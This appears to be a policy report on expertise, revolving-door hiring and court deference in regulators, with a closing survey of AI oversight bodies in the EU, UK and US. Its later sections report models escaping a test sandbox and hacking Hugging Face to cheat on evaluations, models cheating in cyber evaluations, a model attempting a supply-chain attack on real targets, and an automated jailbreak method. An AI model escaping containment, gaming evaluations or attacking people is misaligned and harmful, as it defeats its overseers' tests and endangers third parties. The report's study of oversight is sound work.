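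The researchers looked at accounts that companies later had to correct, to find out what reviewers had missed. According to the McCombs School's account of the version published in *The Accounting Review*, teams with a connected reviewer had flagged the error 16% to 19% of the time, depending on team size, compared with 32% for other teams. The gap was smaller in the 2024 working paper, where connected teams were about 30% less likely to catch an error. Connected reviewers asked fewer questions about the part of the accounts that was wrong, and when they did ask, the company was less likely to correct it.

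Toynbee suspects that the reviewers did this unconsciously. McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* points out that the reviewers had no financial stake in the result. Shared training might also be part of the reason. A reviewer who learned to read an accounting rule the way Deloitte does could easily miss an error that Deloitte's auditors missed. Former employees of an AI company might likewise share its view of which tests matter.

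The effect was strongest in a reviewer's first three to five years at the SEC and then began to fade, whereas at medical device plants familiarity became a bigger problem with repeated visits. The effect at the SEC was also weaker in reviewers who had worked elsewhere between the accounting firm and the SEC.

The study doesn't show that people from industry make worse regulators than others. Most of the SEC's reviewers came from the Big Four, so many of the teams that caught more errors probably also included former auditors, who were reviewing the clients of rival firms. Connected teams may also have had errors that were harder to spot, since the SEC, not the researchers, assigned the reviews.

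### Future employers

The best support for the skill theory comes from the same agency. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, traced the careers of 336 SEC trial lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them left for private law firms. Because 93% of the cases settled, the researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the SEC charged the chief executive, rather than by wins.

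The lawyers who left for private firms had won larger damages than their colleagues, but their cases were no more likely to involve criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. The difference was clearer among those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile for such work, rather than one in the middle of the range, was associated with 28% higher damages. Criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely, and charges against the chief executive 7.4% more likely. There was also some leniency, with weaker enforcement on a few measures among lawyers based in Washington, near the SEC's senior officials, and among those who joined firms with many former SEC staff.

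Patent examiners behaved differently. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) analysed just over a million decisions at the US patent office, where examiners in each specialist unit receive applications more or less at random. Most inventors apply through law firms, which also hire examiners. After two years an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a new patent attorney can earn up to $160,000.

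Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. They were also more generous to other firms in the same postal area as their eventual employer, which suggests they were trying to please several possible employers. A future employer's chance of a grant was about 16 percentage points higher in years of strong private job growth and about 7 points higher in years of weak growth. The extra patents seem to have been worse, since patents granted to a future employer received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents.

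An examiner might have admired a firm for its good applications and then applied for a job there. To test this, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at where examiners had gone to university, a choice the examiners made before joining the patent office. Examiners who later left for law firms were more generous to firms near their old university, but those who stayed were not.

### Why the results differ

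The patent study contains some evidence for both theories. Examiners who later left for law firms were lenient towards their future employers, but the other patents they granted received 6% to 9% more citations than their colleagues' patents. They may have been better examiners who made exceptions for firms they wanted to join. Tabakovic and Wollmann are reluctant to conclude much from this, because the two groups of examiners could differ in other ways.

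The two jobs also reward different behaviour. A patent law firm benefits whenever an examiner grants one of its applications. A firm that defends companies against the SEC gains little from hiring a lawyer who was lenient with another firm's client, and more from hiring one who has won hard cases. Patent examiners also work more privately than trial lawyers, who face an opponent in public. An examiner decides largely alone, and a supervisor's approval is mostly a formality.

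SEC lawyers could still have been lenient before a case began. deHaan and colleagues found no sign of leniency when they compared cases with more and less media attention, but they could not see the investigations that the SEC dropped. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs*, offer evidence of such leniency. Senior US officials may not contact their old agency about its business for a year after they leave. The rule applies only above a salary threshold ($172,400 in 2021), and it did not cover the SEC until 2014. Once it did, SEC lawyers above the threshold had worse prospects outside government and became more active in enforcement. This suggests that they had been holding back, though more enforcement is not always better.

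Approvals of genetically modified crops also fit the leniency theory. Katic (2015), in *Antecedents and Consequences of the Revolving Door*, found that firms with ties to an official at the US Department of Agriculture got more favourable decisions while the official was in office, but not after the official joined the firm. The firms probably gained from influence rather than expertise, since they should have benefited most from the official's expertise after the move.

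*Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024) compared the leaders of 50 US agencies and found that those with private-sector careers oversaw 53% more enforcement actions a year than those without. Their agencies' rules were also more likely to be unusually complex, which may lead firms to pay more for people who understand them. However, presidents choose these leaders and may pick industry veterans for agencies that are about to become more active anyway.

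A technologist who tests AI models for a government would have incentives both to be rigorous and to be lenient. AI companies want people who are good at finding flaws in models, so doing the job well improves the tester's job prospects. But there are only a few leading developers, and the tester's next employer could easily be the company whose model is being tested. The risk of leniency is probably greatest where one tester makes a judgement that nobody else checks.

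### Recusal

The SEC study suggests that an agency can hire from industry if it keeps new recruits away from their former employers' business. The SEC seems to do this for only about a year. In their first year, reviewers had a 3% chance of being assigned a company that their old firm audited. In their second year the chance was 25%, about what one would expect if the SEC ignored the tie and the four firms had similar numbers of clients. Kubic notes that the American Accounting Association bars people from reviewing work from their former institution for five years.

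A rule that bars staff from testing a former employer's models for five years can leave a small agency short of testers. Suppose an agency has eight people who test AI models, and three of them came from the same developer. Only the other five could test that developer's models. If one of the three is the agency's only specialist in biological risks, nobody could test those models for such risks.

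Pairing the specialist with an independent colleague may not prevent bias, because SEC teams did worse if even one member was connected. The specialist could instead explain the developer's systems to the team but let others choose the questions and make the final judgement. Nobody seems to have tested whether this would keep the knowledge and remove the bias.

Federal ethics law also requires officials to step back from certain matters while they negotiate for a job, according to Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors*. This requirement helps once talks have begun, but the patent examiners were generous to firms that were only potential employers.

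### Restrictions on the next job

A cooling-off period limits what officials may do after they leave government. US laws mainly restrict attempts to influence former colleagues, as the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments* explains. They would not generally stop a government tester from joining an AI company and helping it prepare for the government's tests. A technologist's knowledge of those tests may be worth more to the company than any contacts.

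Officials can also avoid the one-year rule by keeping their salaries just below the threshold at which it applies. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found unusually many officials just below that threshold in 33 agencies, and estimated that they gave up about $6,400 in pay to stay under it. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* reports similar behavior among congressional staff.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues used a model to estimate how other policies would affect leniency and the supply of people willing to work for the government.

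| Policy | Leniency | Supply of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the restriction to two years | Down 0.5% | Down 0.13% |
| Abolish the restriction | Up 1.7% | Up 0.2% |
| Double the chance of catching and reprimanding lenient officials | Down 50% | Down 4.1% |

The exact figures depend on the version of the model. In Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, abolishing the restriction raises leniency by almost 3%. In either version, checking what officials do matters much more than the length of the cooling-off period. The model predicts that closer checks would deter some recruits, because government experience would do less for their later careers.

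Real bans may deter more people than the model suggests. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) studied state laws that make former legislators wait before they lobby. The laws cut the share of legislators who registered as lobbyists within a year of leaving office from 6.1% to about 2.2%, but the number of new candidates also fell by about 15%. Engineers might react more strongly to a ban on working in their industry, because a legislator barred from lobbying can still practise law or run a business, while an AI researcher will have a lot to catch up on after a year away from AI.

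### Shares, secondments and pay

An official who owns shares in an AI company can profit from a favourable test result. Selling the shares removes that incentive, but it can cost the official a lot of money and does not remove old loyalties or habits of thought.

According to Dean Ball, the former Trump administration adviser who proposed competing private regulators for AI, Collin Burns gave up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country in April 2026 to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's unit for testing advanced AI models. Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic. The White House forced him out after four days, according to *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), Slashdot's summary of a Washington Post report that relied on anonymous sources. Officials were reportedly concerned about his work for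 Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. The Commerce Department said it changed its mind while Burns was still going through the hiring process (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

This administration did not disqualify people simply for having ties to the technology industry. Two Silicon Valley figures, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, were among the main writers of its AI policy, though by June 2026 Sacks had stepped back from daily work and Krishnan was preparing to leave, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The particular company seems to have counted against Burns. Other researchers may now hesitate to sell their shares for a government job they could lose within a week.

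The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, and had earlier run the Energy Department's Office of Science, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. Fall resigned after a few months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Recruiting from nonprofits and government laboratories avoids most of the conflict of interest, but these recruits may have less direct experience of building the newest models.

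A secondment lets an agency borrow an expert for a fixed term. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, told the Washington Examiner that both Biden and Trump had hired AI experts under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which he described as a way to bring technical academics into government (*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*). Secondments suit academics better than company employees. Someone on a two-year loan from an AI company would spend the whole term in the period when the SEC's reviewers were most biased, and would know all along who their next employer was.

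Higher pay is the one remedy that should help agencies both recruit and keep experts. The increase would have to be large to compete with AI companies. Under the US rules, a raise that takes an official over the salary threshold also triggers the one-year restriction, so some of the people the agency most wants to keep may prefer to turn down the raise.

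## How far do politics and legal powers limit what expert staff can achieve?

An agency can recruit excellent engineers, keep them off matters involving their former employers, and still achieve little. The law may not cover the problem, the agency may lack the money to take a large firm to court, or its leaders may prefer to leave the firm alone. People who think regulators usually fail for these reasons expect technologists to make little difference.

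### The case that knowledge matters little

American regulators have often known enough to do better. SEC staff caught Madoff in lies and did not follow up. The offshore drilling regulator ignored its own study of how to make blowout preventers more reliable. The leaders of these agencies would have ignored what better-informed staff told them too.

An agency can have plenty of expertise but too little money to make full use of it. A tax inspector who knows exactly how companies hide income can still audit only a limited number of them. The budget of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, fell by 20% in the decade after 2010, and the agency lost 22% of its staff, according to *Bureaucratic autonomy and the policymaking capacity of United States agencies, 1998–2021* (Bednar, 2023).

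The law professor Wagner (2021) told Congress that most experts in the executive branch work under political appointees, who can alter the technical analysis behind a decision. Wagner (2025) argues that American administrative law also impedes agency experts and sometimes prevents them from producing work with integrity.

Political support may even explain both an agency's expertise and its success. In 2019 the Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land, announced it would move its headquarters from Washington to a small city in Colorado. The headquarters lost 34% of its employees with more than 25 years' experience, and staff told reporters that the loss delayed policy work. A former official at its parent department called the move an intentional effort to "hobble the agency". If politicians let experts stay only where they want strong regulation, agencies with experts will do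 better even if the experts contribute nothing.

### Officials at odds with the president

*Personnel is Policy* (Bellodi, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) examines how much political agreement matters by linking federal rules to the personnel and voter registration records of the officials who ran them. An earlier version (2025) covers 35,657 rules and 14,848 officials between 1997 and 2023, and identifies the party of 56% of the officials. Of those identified, 63% were Democrats and 21% Republicans.

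The researchers call an official "aligned" if the official belongs to the president's party. They used changes in alignment over time, which can happen when a rule passes from a misaligned official to an aligned one or when a new president takes office and the same official becomes misaligned. Simply comparing aligned and misaligned officials could mislead, because leaders might give them different kinds of rules.

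| Result | Average | Difference when all the officials on a rule are aligned, compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of completing the rule in a given month | 3.8% | 0.35 points higher |
| Length of White House review | 71 days | 7 days shorter |
| Share of public comments that oppose the rule | 36% | 4 points lower |
| Words per sentence in the final text | 58 | 1.5 fewer |
| Chance of a court challenge to a major rule | 25% | 7 to 9 points lower |

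These effects are mostly modest. If the monthly chance of completion stayed constant, a typical rule would take a little over two years, and having only misaligned officials would add two to three months. The difference in court challenges is larger, but it is based on only 1,043 major rules, those with an expected economic impact of at least $100m, and a challenged rule can still be upheld.

Feinstein and Wood (2023) found that politically divided agencies took longer over their rules and were more willing to consider late comments, which gave appointees time to hear from outside experts they trusted. These agencies still completed as large a share of their proposed rules as united ones did, so delay does not necessarily mean that officials are sabotaging the president.

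Agency leaders seem willing to accept political disagreement to get expertise when they assign officials to rules. An official who had no relevant expertise and did not share the president's politics had about a 0.4% chance of being assigned to a given rule. Expertise in the part of the federal code that the rule would amend raised the chance to about 7%. Political alignment raised it by less than 0.05 percentage points, and in some versions of the analysis had no detectable effect.

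Bellodi and colleagues estimate that excluding misaligned officials would reduce the government's stock of rulemaking expertise by 36%. At least one expert was available for 75% of the rules, but an aligned expert was available for only 57%.

This is good evidence that leaders value expertise, but weaker evidence that expertise improves regulation. Civil service protections may limit whom leaders can choose, and the study doesn't estimate what happens to a rule when a novice is in charge of it. The study also defines experts as people who know a field of regulation, who may have no technical training.

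### Measuring an agency's capacity

Bednar's 2023 study comes closer to measuring what knowledgeable staff contribute. It uses more than 190 million annual personnel records to score 261 US agencies on their capacity to make policy from 1998 to 2021. Bednar first picked out employees whose job descriptions include work such as developing regulations, then combined five measures for each agency and year:

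- the share of these employees with a college education, 74% on average
- their average length of service, about 15.6 years
- their average salary, about $116,000 in 2020 dollars
- their share of the agency's whole workforce
- their number

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the SEC and the FTC are among the ten major agencies with the highest average scores. The Department of Homeland Security has the lowest average score, although it has one of the largest policy staffs.

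Bednar then looked at significant rules begun in the first terms of Presidents Bush, Obama and Trump, using each agency's capacity score from just before the president took office. An agency that scored one standard deviation above the average was 12% more likely than an average agency to finish a pending rule at any given time. This estimate controls for the agency's workload, its independence and whether its politics matched the president's, so capacity seems to matter even when political agreement is held constant.

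For comparison, the figures from Bellodi and colleagues imply that a rule with only aligned officials is more likely to finish in a given month than a rule with none, by about 9% of the average likelihood. The two numbers measure different things, but neither suggests that politics matters far more than capacity, or the reverse.

Bednar (2025) used a survey of federal executives and more than 5,000 rulemakings to argue that presidents often fail to carry out their plans because agencies lack the capacity. By this argument, a determined leader needs capable staff even more than an indifferent one.

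The scores are weak evidence about technologists in particular, because a degree in history counts the same as one in computer science, and high salaries may reflect seniority more than skill. Bednar also warns against using the scores to judge an agency's capacity for enforcement. The SEC's high ranking illustrates the problem, since an agency can be well equipped to write rules and still bungle an examination. An agency may also finish a rule quickly without reducing harm.

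### What courts still accept from experts

Even a well-informed rule can fail in court. For forty years American judges followed a doctrine called *Chevron*, after a 1984 case. It required them to accept any permissible agency interpretation of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read the statute differently. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

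The ruling changed much less about questions of fact and policy, on which courts must still defer to agencies. Suppose a statute protects data that is "reasonably linkable" to a person, and an agency writes a rule that counts hashed email addresses as such data. The judge decides what "reasonably linkable" means. But whether advertising firms can match hashed addresses to people is a factual question, and the judge should normally accept the agency's answer if the evidence supports it. An agency with technologists could run the match itself and publish the results with the rule.

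Those results might also help with the legal question. The Court said an agency's interpretation can't bind a judge but can be especially informative when it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. Congress may also explicitly give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to set "appropriate" limits. A judge then checks whether the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly.

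In May 2025 the Court went further for environmental reviews, holding that agencies deserve "substantial deference" when they decide what an environmental impact statement should cover, according to Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025). Courts therefore defer less to agencies than they used to on what a law means, but still defer, at least in some fields, on technical judgements.

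Early results suggest that agencies lose somewhat more often than they did before the *Loper Bright* ruling. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* examined 91 cases from the first 14 months after the ruling and found that judges agreed with the agency's interpretation in 52 of them, or 57%. *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker, 2017) found that appeals courts upheld 71% of 1,558 interpretations between 2003 and 2013. In the *Loper* study, agencies won 16 of the 18 cases in which judges decided that the law gave the agency discretion.

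Judges' respect for an agency's experience made no visible difference to how often agencies won. In the other cases where judges worked out the best reading of an ambiguous term, agencies won 8 of the 15 (53%) in which the judge considered factors such as the agency's experience and the quality of its reasoning, and 19 of the 34 (56%) in which the judge did not. These numbers are small, and some of the cases concerned terms such as "crime of child abuse", which engineering expertise would not have helped to interpret.

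The center is an advocacy group that favours regulation. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which supports the ruling, disputes parts of the center's analysis. But in *De Novo Review Is Working*, the foundation agrees that it is still an open question how much respect judges owe to an interpretation based on an agency's scientific or technical expertise. In January 2026, a Justice Department lawyer said that appeals courts were still mostly upholding agencies (Lucero, 2026, *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*).

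Win rates are an unreliable measure of how deference affects agencies. *Deference Realities* (Stiglitz, 2026), a study based on about 500,000 published decisions, lists many obstacles to inferring that effect. For example, if agencies respond to stricter judges by writing more cautious rules, they may win just as often while regulating less.

An agency that sues a company gets no such deference and must prove its facts like any other plaintiff. *Loper Bright* therefore does little to reduce what technologists can contribute to enforcement cases.

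### Who can dismiss a commissioner

Congress gave the leaders of many regulators fixed terms and let the president dismiss them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. It hoped that commissioners would have time to become experts and would not simply follow the party in power. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935).

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, on the grounds that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for him 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). The president may now dismiss FTC commissioners at will, and the reasoning applies to other commissions that exercise executive power.

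On the same day, however, the Court held by five votes to four that the protection against removing governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, without cause is constitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The Court also said that Congress may set up independent bodies to help with its own work. An advisory office like the one Congress closed in 1995 would probably be protected from the president, but Congress could still close it.

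The justices disagreed about whether independence supports expertise. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that freeing officials from the president does not lead to a "promised land of technocratic governance" and often makes them more subservient to Congress. Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that long, secure terms help an agency build expertise and keep it from becoming a political instrument. She added that the FTC's priorities had shifted between administrations even when its commissioners were protected.

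Bednar's scores give Sotomayor some support. A one-standard-deviation increase in an agency's independence went with an increase of more than a quarter of a standard deviation in its capacity, after allowing for its age, ideology and field. Gailmard and Patty's model predicts this, because officials invest in knowledge when they expect to be able to use it. But Neal Devins and David Lewis, in a study that Bednar discusses, found no clear difference in staff skills between independent commissions and other agencies, using ratings from an existing survey of federal executives. Congress may also have granted independence to agencies that already needed highly qualified people.

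*Slaughter* was about commissioners, so its effect on the technologists who work for them will probably be indirect. An engineer who has spent two years investigating a company may see the case dropped after one phone call to a commissioner who wants to keep the job. If that happens often, the engineers with the best prospects elsewhere are likely to leave first.

### How knowledge can create power

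In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of drug regulation at the FDA, Daniel Carpenter argues that an agency can strengthen both its powers and its leaders' will to act, which the case against expertise treats as fixed. He attributes the FDA's power largely to its reputation among doctors, scientists, companies, judges and legislators. A company that expects the FDA to be right, and expects others to believe the agency, will often give in without contesting its decision.

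In the best-known example, a company applied in 1960 to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. The FDA reviewer, a doctor and pharmacologist named Frances Kelsey, repeatedly judged the evidence of safety inadequate, and the drug still had not been approved when doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress gave the FDA the power to demand proof that new drugs work, in addition to proof that they are safe.

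Kelsey needed legal power, which came from a 1938 law that required companies to submit safety evidence before selling a drug. Horror at the birth defects also did much to get the new law passed, and the Senate had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959. But a less knowledgeable reviewer might well have approved thalidomide, and Congress would then have had less reason to trust the FDA with more authority.

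Expertise can also make regulators more willing to act. A commissioner nervous about suing a large company has less to fear if a technologist can show the judge exactly where the data went. The private age check that France's shared technical unit helped build probably gave the media regulator similar confidence.

A reputation takes years to build, however, and protects an agency only if the people who respect the agency have influence. The CFPB's technologists had worked there for about three years when the administration fired them.

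### Telling the two views apart

An agency with too few technologists for every investigation could test these views by assigning them at random to half of its new ones. Suppose, for illustration, that it opens 200 investigations a year and its leaders normally take action in 40. If the leaders' willingness to act is the limit, they should act in about 20 of the 100 investigations with technologists and 20 of the 100 without. If weak evidence is the limit, they should act in more of the investigations with technologists, perhaps 35. If they do act more often but judges then rule that the law doesn't cover the conduct, the limit is the agency's legal authority.

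The agency would also have to track the total number of cases it brings. If it can afford only 40 a year, its leaders might take 30 from the group with technologists and 10 from the other. Comparing the two groups would then make the technologists look very effective, even though the agency was bringing no more cases than before. The technologists might still have helped it choose better cases, but only a larger budget would let it pursue the rest.

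## What machine-learning expertise do AI oversight bodies have today?

The UK's AI Security Institute has the most researchers of any body that oversees advanced AI, with more than 100 technical staff, but it has no power to make companies cooperate. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and access to models, but its unit for the most advanced models has only about 40 people. The US government has held back new models while the centre that tests them has struggled to keep a director.

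### What the AI Office can do

The European Commission set up the AI Office in 2024 to carry out the EU's AI Act. The office supervises the providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and has been able to enforce the rules for these providers since 2 August 2026.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that are meant to escalate. The office can first require a provider to hand over technical documents and summaries of its training data. If these are not enough, or if the office's scientific panel warns of a serious risk, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then order the provider to reduce a risk or, in the worst case, withdraw the model from the market. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of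 its worldwide turnover, which would be more than €9bn for Google's parent company.

These powers have gaps. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Act also generally exempts testing before a model's release, although testing can cause harm. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on their evaluation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report that it was unclear how enforcement would apply to the breach, a legal question that more engineers at the AI Office would not have settled.

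The office has so far used mainly the first of its three powers. On 24 August it sent formal requests for information to providers, with extra questions for those whose models may pose large-scale risks. Mätzler, who represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Mätzler thinks the office was well prepared, which is some evidence of competence from a source with no obvious reason to flatter it.

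In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including their number and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament wrote to EU leaders the same month to call for full enforcement of the Act, from information requests up to evaluations, market removals and fines. Their letter also asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers say about computing use and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on the providers' own declarations. The FAA similarly relied on Boeing's description of MCAS.

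The office's four months without a fine are weak evidence that it lacks skill. The Commission began enforcing its law on online platforms in 2023 and opened several cases within months, but it fined nobody in the first year, even though that team had more staff and years of experience with competition cases.

### Who works at the AI Office

The European AI Office had more than 140 staff in mid-2026, but many of them don't work on enforcement. Its six units include ones for robotics, health and "AI for societal good", according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units that enforce the Act had 71 people between them. By September 2025, 27 companies had signed the office's code of practice for general-purpose models, so the two units had fewer than three people per signatory, and those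 people also have other duties.

The safety unit of the European Commission's AI Office examines how providers of the most advanced models handle risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put its size at 36 in July. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, gives the Commission's figure as over 40, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That could mean as few as 21 people with technical backgrounds, and a cybersecurity specialist may never have trained or tested a large model.

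The office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and on the Commission's algorithm-testing centre. But the panel held its first meeting only around the time enforcement began, and Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models.

### Hiring in Brussels

In September 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In mid-2026 it had "more than 140", so it probably missed the target or lost people almost as fast as it hired them.

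Transformer describes several obstacles:

- Recent job adverts offered between $55,000 and $120,000, with little tax to pay. Technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than $1m.
- Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited.
- Staff must be EU citizens, and there was political pressure to balance nationalities.
- Many of Europe's best AI researchers had moved to the United States or preferred cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

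At least two people left the AI Office for the UK institute in 2025, so the office was also losing staff to another government.

The longest documented delay was in appointing the lead scientific adviser, who helps test models. Applications closed in December 2024. Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, argued against filling the post from inside the Commission, because a weak appointment would make it harder to attract other scientists. The office chose an outsider, Alessandro Abate, a computer science professor at Oxford. The European Commission announced his appointment in August 2026, about 20 months after applications closed (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

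The office is now trying to expand. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications for about 40 enforcement jobs in 2027, if the budget allows. The office is seeking people who can evaluate models, attack their safeguards, secure their weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) or study how they affect society. It also wants experts in AI chips, auditing, forecasting and particular dangers such as biological weapons. Such a specific list suggests that the office knows which skills it lacks.

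Not all of the 40 will be technologists, since the call also covers lawyers, paralegals and operations staff. If the office fills every post and nobody leaves, the two enforcement units will have about 111 people. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the units needed at least 200. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

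The terms are a more serious problem than the number. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a total of no more than six. Applicants must be EU citizens, speak two EU languages and pass a standard test. As Gailmard and Patty's model would predict, a machine-learning engineer on a one-year contract has little reason to master EU enforcement procedure, and one who does must still leave after six years. However, short contracts let the office replace people whose technical skills have become outdated.

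### The UK's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the government's science and technology department. Transformer reported in 2025 that Britain had no law like the EU's AI Act for the institute to apply, and the institute still describes its work with developers as voluntary. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, writes that the institute is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow louder.

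The UK's AI Security Institute has far better resources for research than the AI Office. In August 2025 it had about 250 staff, roughly 90 of them technical. By mid-2026 it reported more than 100 technical staff, £66m a year and priority access to over £1.5bn worth of public computing power. It also tests leading models before release. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120m, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, but the new staff and tests have yet to follow.

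The institute avoids several of the AI Office's hiring problems. It adds a "technical talent allowance" to the ordinary civil service salary and can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs. Candidates submit a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests such as a coding exercise, and have two to four interviews. But some jobs need security clearance, which usually requires at least two years' recent residence in the UK, so fewer people are eligible for the most sensitive work.

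Retaining senior people may be harder. By late 2026 the AI Security Institute described Geoffrey Irving, who had joined from Google DeepMind, as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director. It had no technical vacancies at the time, possibly because its teams were full or because it was waiting for the new funding.

The institute's staff have published many results. In 2026 they found that two recent open models, which anyone can download, were about as good at cyberattack tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government can use a figure like that to estimate how long it has to prepare for a new capability.

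Other results show why a regulator may need staff who can run tests themselves. The AI Security Institute found that standard evaluations understate what AI agents can do by limiting how much computing power an agent may use on a task. It also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. An official who only read a company's test scores would probably miss both problems.

The institute also looks for weaknesses in developers' defences. In February 2026 it published an automated method for producing "universal jailbreaks", inputs that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. The method worked against the best-defended systems. Institute staff have also tested the monitors that AI companies use internally to watch their models, and have worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to improve security.

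Most of this is the institute's output rather than its effect on companies. The institute says its access lets it support companies' safety decisions, but its summary of that work gives no example of a company delaying a release or strengthening a safeguard as a result. Some effects are probably confidential, since flaws in a safeguard should stay private until the developer has fixed them.

The institute's expertise did not prevent it from making a serious mistake. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that others rely on. The institute disclosed the incident, investigated why the model had behaved this way and tightened the security of its tests, though it said in October that work remained. Testing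 dangerous capabilities can itself cause harm, so an oversight body that does it needs engineers who can contain a model as well as researchers who can assess what it can do.

### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose framework for managing AI risks is voluntary. The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law in August 2026, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). CAISI therefore depends on developers' cooperation to test unreleased models.

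The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published joint work with the UK AI Security Institute. In 2024, when the US body was called the US AI Safety Institute, it helped test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. In July 2026 the two bodies reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability.

CAISI's leadership has been unstable. Collin Burns was removed after four days, and Chris Fall resigned. CAISI also has to recruit through the federal system. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* describes federal hiring as burdensome and federal pay as uncompetitive for AI jobs. The think tank proposes higher salaries for technical staff and a reserve of experts who could help the government while keeping their private careers. A reserve might provide scarce skills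 quickly, but its members would still work for the companies the government needs to examine.

The US government has nevertheless shown that it can suspend or delay a model. In mid-2026 Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities. Fortune (2026) reports that the administration acted with few rules and little transparency. It is unclear how much CAISI's testers contributed to those decisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Leaders Letter on OpenAI Hugging Face Incident* (2026) complains that the government had only a limited view of the most advanced models and had not published a clear process for evaluating them.

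### National authorities in Europe

National authorities enforce the AI Act for most systems built on someone else's model, such as a hospital's triage software or a company's tool for sorting job applications. Spain created a new agency, AESIA, for this work, while Germany's government chose the Bundesnetzagentur, which already regulates telecoms and energy networks. A new agency has to recruit almost all its staff, whereas an established one has investigators and lawyers but may have few people who understand machine learning.

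The Commission said in August 2026 that effective enforcement would depend on countries properly designating these authorities and giving them adequate resources. Europe's data protection authorities are a discouraging precedent, since several had hardly any technical specialists in 2020.

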